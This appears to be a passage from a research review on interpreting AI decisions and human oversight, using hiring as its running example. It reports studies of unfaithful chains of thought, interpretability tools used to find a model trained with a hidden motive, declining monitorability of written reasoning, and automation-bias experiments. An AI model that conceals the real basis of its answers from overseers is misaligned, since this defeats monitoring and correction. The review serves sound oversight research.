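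In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models specially trained in reasoning, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, did so in 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

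In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Scores ranged from about 40% to 90% across the models. In a companion paper, Young used three methods to judge whether the same 10,276 chains of thought mentioned the hint. The methods gave overall scores of 70%, 74% and 83%, and ranked the models differently. Comparing scores from different studies is therefore risky, so the results in *Lie to Me* are not clear evidence of progress.

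Young's most useful finding for an overseer is that, by a keyword count, about 87% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint but only about 29% of the final answers did. A recruitment tool that displays a verdict and a short explanation but discards the chain of thought therefore loses the text more likely to acknowledge a hint.

The difficulty of using a hint also affects whether the chain of thought reveals it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the research organisation METR reran the test with hints that were harder to use, such as ones that needed several steps of calculation. When a model could not use the hint without writing out the steps, the chain of thought nearly always showed them. This is reassuring for complicated reasoning but less so for recruitment, because a surname can influence a decision without any intermediate steps, which is consistent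 with what Karvonen and Marks found.

A reason that appears in the chain of thought is thus worth following up. If a recruiter reads there that the applicant "may not fit the team culturally", they have good reason to reread the CV. They can conclude very little from the absence of such a remark.

A model's written reasoning may become less informative to operators. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models rely less on written reasoning, METR's reassuring result will apply to fewer cases.

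### Stated and computed confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes almost no effort. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, regardless of how often they were wrong. The models probably learned this from people, who express confidence in the same way.

The probabilities a model computes for its possible answers can be a better guide to its accuracy, but further training may make them less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the final training that made it a helpful assistant, and matched it much less closely afterward. Both results concern old models. A provider would have to repeat the comparison on its own model, with its own kind of question, and again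 after each update.

A third option needs neither a stated figure nor the probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, had a model answer each question several times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and measured how evenly the answers spread over the groups:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

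p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ is the share in the second, and so on. If ten runs on a CV all end in "not recommended", the entropy is 0. If six end in "not recommended" and four in "recommended", it is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. In the researchers' tests, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. For the simpler methods they compared, the figure was about 70%.

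This makes the entropy a decent warning that an answer is more or less arbitrary, but it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If the ranking tool consistently misreads a Polish job title as a junior one, ten runs will give the same answer and the entropy will be zero.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The remaining tools work on activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. To build the simplest tool, a probe, researchers collect the activations for, say, 1,000 texts by native speakers of English and 1,000 by non-native speakers, then fit a formula that uses a weighted sum of the numbers to distinguish the two sets. If the formula also works on new texts, the activations contain information about the writer's native language.

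The activations of at least some models evidently contain information about a writer's native language. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at naming that language from descriptions of its own activations while it processed an essay than from the essay itself. A recruiter would want to know that, but it does not follow that the information affected a verdict. Probes detect correlations and not causal variables, as *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* notes in a section heading.

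Researchers have to change a model's activations to show that they affect its output. Karvonen and Marks did this in open models by finding the directions in the activations that corresponded to race and gender and neutralising them while the model ran. The gap in interview rates fell to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, which is good evidence that the gap arose through those directions.

A probe answers only a question that somebody thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to list everything in the activations without deciding beforehand what to look for. It approximates each activation a as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

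a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training reduces the sum of this approximation's error and a penalty on the strengths f. The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers then read the passages in which one item, or feature, is strongest and label it. Experiments support some of these labels. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues increased the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

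In practice, these tools produce too much output for people to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), part of a series of informal research notes, reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature readings, many of them about syntax or particular words. The researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole reply before listing the features. For a test reply that gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the answer is 88, the ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description 77% of the time, but they were worse than the ordinary features at telling one reply from nine others, at 74% against 95%.

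Plausible labels, like sensible-looking heat maps on X-rays, are not enough to show that an interpretation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield convincing explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

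### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to study how the active features led to the answer to a single prompt, which knowing the features alone does not show. They replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation built from features, then calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They draw these contributions as a graph with arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. To check the graph, they suppress or swap features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph implies.

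In one of the best-known cases, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is about as close as anyone has come to the loan officer's test of removing one missed payment and watching the score change.

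The same researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only part of what the model did. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's introduction to this research, says that its developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do. At the time, analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take an expert hours, and a CV and a job advertisement run to well over a thousand words. An employer therefore could not count on a satisfactory graph for the applicant ranked 143rd, even with the model maker's full cooperation.

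### Translating activity into text

A newer method produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation a and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training reduces the average of

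|a − reconstruction|²

so the first copy learns to write descriptions from which the second can work. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the user's "real" language were in question. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

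Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more formal test, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, agents found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in under 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but agents with the new tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

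However, the training does not reward descriptions for being true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. An independent version of the tool, by Chalnev, showed a somewhat similar pattern. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

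Before the main training of a natural language autoencoder, the copy of the model that describes activations is trained on another model's guesses about what an activation might contain. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these guesses with entirely implausible ones. The finished tool reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

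Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the normal tools also make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall with further training. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might identify the subject correctly but name a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true if they concerned general themes rather than details, or if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Readers can check these claims against the text, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning that way, and it is not clear that the same patterns hold for those claims.

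Bazzani and Mossing came closest to testing the claims an overseer cares about, using a variant of the hint test. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark from it and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. An AI judge then had to determine whether the mark was the cause, using a description of the activation at the mark.

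Several improvements to the tool, including readings from many layers and a reward for true claims, raised its scores on most other tests but left its score on this one roughly unchanged. Training beyond the early stage did not help either. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite another study in which several methods of reading activations were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

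One such question is whether the verdict would have been different with another surname. Changing the name and running the model again is a crude test, but it looks more dependable here than the most advanced tools available. Reading activations is more useful when nobody yet knows what to ask, as with the replies in Russian.

Better tools may narrow the gap. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction, which a person can inspect. The method recovered the gist of texts up to 17 percentage points more often than the best existing method. The improvement is in recovering what the model was given, which is easier than recovering why it answered as it did.

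### How far the builders trust these tools

By the end of 2026, two leading research groups had lowered their ambitions for fully explaining how models work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar statement on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and monitors that the company runs in production build on this translation. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This admission is more credible because Anthropic has an interest in promoting its own invention.

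Some researchers are still pursuing the larger goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used single neurons to detect harmful text without any training, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata is right, Bowman's verdict may not hold for long. Even so, understanding individual neurons is not the same as understanding the reasoning behind an output, which is what the recruiter needs.

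### Who can use which tool

An employer or its software provider can use published tools to read the activations of open models. Anthropic has released both code and trained translators for several open models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) did the same for the J++ lens, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation.

The computation required is still an obstacle. A translator writes about 500 tokens per activation. Describing a full 1,000-token CV at a single layer would take about half a million tokens, and the recruiter has 200 CVs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is impractical to cover more than around ten thousand tokens of a transcript, so somebody has to choose which parts to examine.

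Operators of a closed model may not be able to see even its chain of thought. OpenAI, for example, has withheld the raw reasoning of its closed reasoning models since it released the first one in 2024, and shows users a summary instead. None of the hint tests above measured how faithful such summaries are.

| Tool | Access needed | Can the deployer of a closed model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt and rerunning | Permission to submit altered inputs many times | Yes, if the product accepts test applications |
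| Weighting each sentence, as ContextCite does | The probability of a fixed answer under altered prompts | Seldom; repeated runs are a slower substitute |
| The model's own explanation | The output | Yes, but with no assurance that it is true |
| Written chain of thought | The full reasoning text | Often only a summary |
| Stated confidence | The output | Yes, after checking it against known results |
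| Computed probabilities | Probabilities for each token | Only if the supplier passes them on |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Many runs of the same input | Yes, but it misses consistent errors |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Activations | No, unless the model's maker runs them |
| Circuit tracing | Weights, activations and expert time | No, unless the model's maker does it |
| Translation of activity into text | Activations and a translator trained for that model | No, unless the model's maker runs it and shares the results |

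## Experiments with people overseeing scoring and classification systems

Researchers can test whether overseers who have an explanation tool use it to catch errors. They show participants a series of cases with an AI system's output, make some of the outputs wrong on purpose, and count how often people correct them. If they also attach explanations to a random subset of the outputs, they can tell whether the explanations made a difference. Few experiments make this comparison, although it bears most directly on whether an overseer needs to interpret an output.

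### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

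| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced readers did better, by a small margin. All three groups failed to correct most of the wrong suggestions, and they replaced nearly one in five correct suggestions with a wrong grade.

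If the 12 mammograms shown with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, that would explain part of the gap. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids this problem because nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the mark but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the direction agrees with the mammogram results.

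### The same advice with and without an explanation

Thomas Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons, according to the radiology society RSNA. He also worked on an experiment that tested whether explanations help. For that study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) recruited 92 radiologists to grade both breasts in 15 mammograms. Of the 30 AI suggestions, 8 were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions. Another could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, and a third could open both the heatmap and a chart showing how much features such as shape and density had contributed to each suggestion. Four more groups had all the explanations, and three of these first watched a video that praised AI, criticised it or did both.

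Across the groups, the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. Experience in reading mammograms also made no significant difference. This conflicts with the results above, although more than half of these radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

This is close to the comparison an overseer needs, but it is not a strong test. With about 13 people per group on average, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. The heatmaps, drawn by a senior radiologist, marked the area most likely to be abnormal, but the planted errors concerned how suspicious the breast was.

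Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) compared more kinds of explanation in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician judged 5 cases alone and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had an empty one that said only that the model used the patient's diagnostic codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or with relevant rules of thumb for prescribing, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1).

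| Advice | Clinicians' mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct, all kinds of explanation together | 0.384 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, empty explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong, four facts about the patient | 0.262 |
| Wrong, rules of thumb | 0.327 |

When wrong advice came with the four facts, the clinicians scored significantly worse than they did alone, by 0.28 standard deviations. The corresponding figure for wrong advice with no explanation was 0.298. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05, which is larger than the gap between them, and Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between the kinds of explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but weak evidence that an explanation adds to the harm by making the advice more persuasive, and it gives little reason to think that an explanation prevents the harm.

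The clinicians did not notice the effect on themselves. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.67 when they worked alone and 3.62 when the advice was wrong. Knowledge of the technology did not help either. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it, and greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower scores. Training that only teaches overseers to be wary of AI could have a similar result.

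### Professionals who could see the discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, or how much that applicant had repaid.

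About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had recommendations from a model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had recommendations from a model that received neither fact. For both models, the screen showed a grade for each fact the model used, which the researchers had produced with LIME. With the first model, an applicant might get two plus signs for being male, and the rival two minus signs for being female. The researchers also told participants that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate, so these professionals knew more about their system's bias than most recruiters do.

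Participants were no less likely to follow the discriminatory model than the fair one, and they rated the two as equally fair. But neither model influenced them much. Even when a model graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the experiment, calls this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrasts it with automation bias. EU Policy Lab's summary for a general audience, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that the two models were equally influential but not how little influence they had.

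Even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Professionals working without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and, according to the shorter paper, became a bias against women with the discriminatory one. The full report finds this reversal among male participants and a weaker effect among women. The discriminatory model also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair model did not reduce German participants' existing preference for Germans.

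The experiment may show that spotting an unfair system is not enough to stop people from following it, though it is sometimes taken as proof that they cannot spot one. Participants could see that gender and nationality had affected the grades, but the discriminatory model also picked applicants who performed better, so anyone who ignored it expected to earn less. In later interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the participants had epistemic access, and the weak point was their intentions, which an explanation cannot supply.

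No group received recommendations without the grades, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better or worse with an unexplained model. How much participants said they relied on the AI had no significant relation to how much they actually followed it, so a questionnaire may be an unreliable way for employers to check their oversight.

### Teams that do worse than the AI alone

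In the experiments described so far, people with AI advice usually did worse than they would have by accepting all of it:

| Experiment | People without AI | People with AI | Accepting every suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants (Jacobs and colleagues), score from 0 to 1 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.667 |
| Mammograms (Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues), correct grades | No such group | 64% | 73% |
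| Lending, discriminatory model (Gaudeul and colleagues), repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring, discriminatory model (Gaudeul and colleagues), sums solved | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The researchers set the accuracy of the suggestions in the two medical experiments, so those gaps partly result from the design. The lending and hiring experiment used real models, but Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the models on separate data, which may have made them look better than they were.

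*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

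The signal detection condition predicts this result for overseers who are not selective enough about what they override. However, the average is not a judgment on all oversight. The better of the two is a demanding standard, and an employer may not know in advance which that will be. The average also does not measure how much harm people prevented by catching errors.

### Whether people read explanations

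Explanations may make so little difference partly because people hardly read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) came across this by accident in the study reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked people online to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Depending on their group, participants saw either no explanation or coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text showing which facts had mattered most.

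To check whether participants were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling them to pick the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. Some may have read it and refused, since obeying meant giving an answer they knew to be wrong. It was also the easiest case in the set, and the AI had agreed with every participant's first choice. But the response times also suggest inattention. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 45% of cases, and took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

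Reading explanations only when one disagrees with a system's output is a sensible way to save effort, but a recruiter who shares a ranking tool's bias will agree with its rankings and have no reason to read the explanation that might have exposed the bias.

When the AI disagreed with them, the 283 participants in the analysis switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, and their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's own 73%. Text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, although the estimate is imprecise. But participants with no experience of AI who read a text explanation switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with experience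 of AI did better, at 51% and 37%, but Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically.

### Whether a more accurate explanation helps

Developers of explanation tools work hard to make explanations more faithful, assuming that users will then understand the model better. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption with 200 graduates in Britain and the United States. Participants saw a wavy line with a heatmap over it and had to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign. The AI's decision depended on whether one short stretch of the line was a peak or a valley. The line had many similar peaks and valleys, so participants needed the heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group.

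| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with a perfect heatmap, the two poorest ones lowered participants' accuracy by 0.76 and 0.87 standard deviations, which are large effects. The comparison between 100% and 85% faithfulness was inconclusive. Faithfulness matters, but perhaps only up to some level, below which an explanation may be nearly useless. Even a perfect heatmap helped only some participants. Accuracy in that group was either very high or close to chance.

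Participants' opinions of the explanations were unrelated to how well they predicted the AI unless the heatmap was perfect. An overseer with a somewhat unfaithful tool could therefore wrongly feel well informed. The experiment did not test whether people catch errors, because the simulated AI never made any. But it comes closer than the medical experiments to the position of an overseer who cannot judge a case independently and must rely on the explanation.

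### Frequent errors and short sessions

Random assignment makes these experiments the best available evidence on what causes people to catch or miss errors, but they simplify the overseer's job, most seriously by making errors common. Between a quarter and a third of the suggestions were wrong in the mammogram, antidepressant and student experiments. Few employers would buy a system with that error rate. If the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had behaved the same way with a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 80%, below the system's 95%. In practice they would probably defer to such a system more often and so miss a larger share of its errors.

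Research on visual search suggests that people miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained a tool, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An overseer who seldom sees an error may do worse than any of these experiments indicate.

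The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment spent about 20 minutes on their 15 mammograms. Over months of use, people might stop checking altogether, or they might learn where the system fails. Jacobs and colleagues deliberately prevented such learning by presenting each recommendation as the work of a different model. The stakes were also low, because no patient received the wrong drug when a clinician made a mistake. The clinicians received a $20 gift card, and the radiologists got a chance to win a conference ticket. Langer and colleagues point out that reliable conclusions often require several studies, so oversight requirements may need to draw on high-quality reviews that combine many experiments.

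However, more experiments like these would not fully settle whether people can meaningfully oversee a system whose output they cannot interpret. Even the participants who saw no explanation knew what the output meant and could examine the mammogram, the patient's history or the student's grades themselves. In both medical experiments, the researchers also made up the explanations. Neither experiment gave people an opaque model and compared its output alone with the partial, sometimes unfaithful explanation that a real tool would produce.

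### Explanations that did help

Some experiments with real models have found a benefit from explanations. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report two of them in *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human-AI Collaboration*. Workers at an electronics factory checked product images for defects, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. In each experiment, some participants saw only the AI's assessment, while others also saw a heatmap of the image areas that influenced it. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 among the radiologists. Most other experiments lack this comparison, which was made here with experts doing their usual tasks.

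These results can be reconciled with Chapagai and colleagues' finding that heatmaps on chest X-rays barely distinguish true findings from false alarms. A heatmap may contain almost no information about whether the AI is correct and still direct experts to a spot where they can see for themselves whether there is a lesion or a bad solder joint. This would also explain why heatmaps helped radiologists so little when they had to decide how suspicious a breast looked, since finding the right spot does not settle that question.

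*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of checking effort more directly, in five experiments where 731 people had to find a maze's correct exit with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer in easy mazes, but they reduced overreliance in hard ones, because checking the AI's route was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. A list of the facts that lowered an applicant's rank would save the recruiter little of the work of checking the ranking.

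The way software presents an explanation can matter as much as its content. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who got the advice and its explanation straight away, but they liked these designs less. If an employer lets its recruiters choose the version of a tool they find most pleasant, they might therefore choose the least helpful one.

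## Experiments with people reviewing language model output

In most of those experiments, researchers decided whether to attach an explanation to a grade or label. The recruiter's ranking tool comes with an explanation because language models usually give fluent reasons with their answers. Researchers have begun to test how such reasons, and other ways of presenting a model's output, affect the people who check it.

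### Reasons that justify and reasons that report

"The applicant has never led a team, and the job involves leading one" justifies a verdict with grounds the recruiter can check against the CV and the job advertisement. "Frequent job changes lowered this applicant's rank" reports how the verdict came about, which the recruiter cannot confirm by reading the CV. A justification can help the recruiter catch errors even if it played no part in producing the verdict, but a rejected applicant still needs a faithful report of how the verdict was produced.

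A language model's explanation of its answer is usually a justification, but people often take it for a report of how the model reached the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Nine of them thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached the answer, especially when it listed steps or gave sources. One participant who knew the technology well objected that ChatGPT describes "how a normal person would reach the answer".

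The same researchers' main experiment shows that a justification can have little to do with where an answer came from. To prepare it, they gave ChatGPT an answer to each question and asked why that answer was correct, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. ChatGPT gave reasons both times, and these resembled what it wrote when asked the question normally. The explanations for the supplied answers could not have described how those answers arose, because the researchers had chosen them.

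### Explanations and sources

In that experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the participants had answered any given question correctly. A fictional model called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong, though participants did not know the proportion. Its responses included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

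| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions on which intuition misleads. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the last column does not show that any version succeeded.

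Adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 70% to 79% and with its wrong answers from 73% to 80%, averaged over the versions with and without sources. H and F in the signal detection condition therefore both fell. People trusted Theta more but didn't get noticeably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the paper's statistical model, adding an explanation to a right answer without sources multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8.

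Participants didn't seem to notice that some explanations supported wrong answers. They rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Responses with an explanation but no sources scored 5.5 on average whether the answer was right or wrong, while those with neither scored below 3. In wrong-answer cases, an explanation also raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 28% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave an explanation, compared with 65% if it didn't.

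Sources were more useful. Averaged over the versions with and without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers from 73% to 77% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from about 81% to 73%. People were therefore modestly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the gain on wrong answers.

One reason the effect was modest is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them, and 19.5% for people who had none. Comparing the first two figures doesn't isolate the effect of reading a source, since people who click may be more careful anyway. Even after opening a source, participants accepted 63% of the wrong answers. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.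 Kim and colleagues point out that language models also cite sources that are fake or don't support the claim, and that such links might increase trust without helping the reader check the answer.

Participants also did better when an explanation contradicted itself, which three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did by accident. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. This is weaker evidence than the result on sources, because the researchers did not assign contradictions at random and the three questions may differ from the other nine in other ways.

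A recruiter's ranking tool could link each reason for a ranking to the supporting line of the applicant's CV, so that a false statement about the applicant's experience would be easy to spot. These links can't show what the model left out, such as a year spent managing a warehouse.

Judging how well a model's reasons are supported seems hard when there are no links to follow. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had annotators rate 240 model responses, drawn mainly from naval and military scenarios such as whether to engage a hostile ship. The responses scored well for plausibility and for giving usable advice, but only 2.4 out of 5 for making their assumptions, sources or reasoning clear. Annotators barely agreed on that last score, reaching 0.13 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A second reviewer might therefore disagree with the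 first about how well founded a response is, although the study did not test whether anyone could find errors.

### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

Unlike Kim and colleagues' participants, doctors have expertise they can use to check a language model's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of what happens when that output misleads them. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan took part in the summer of 2025, diagnosing six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

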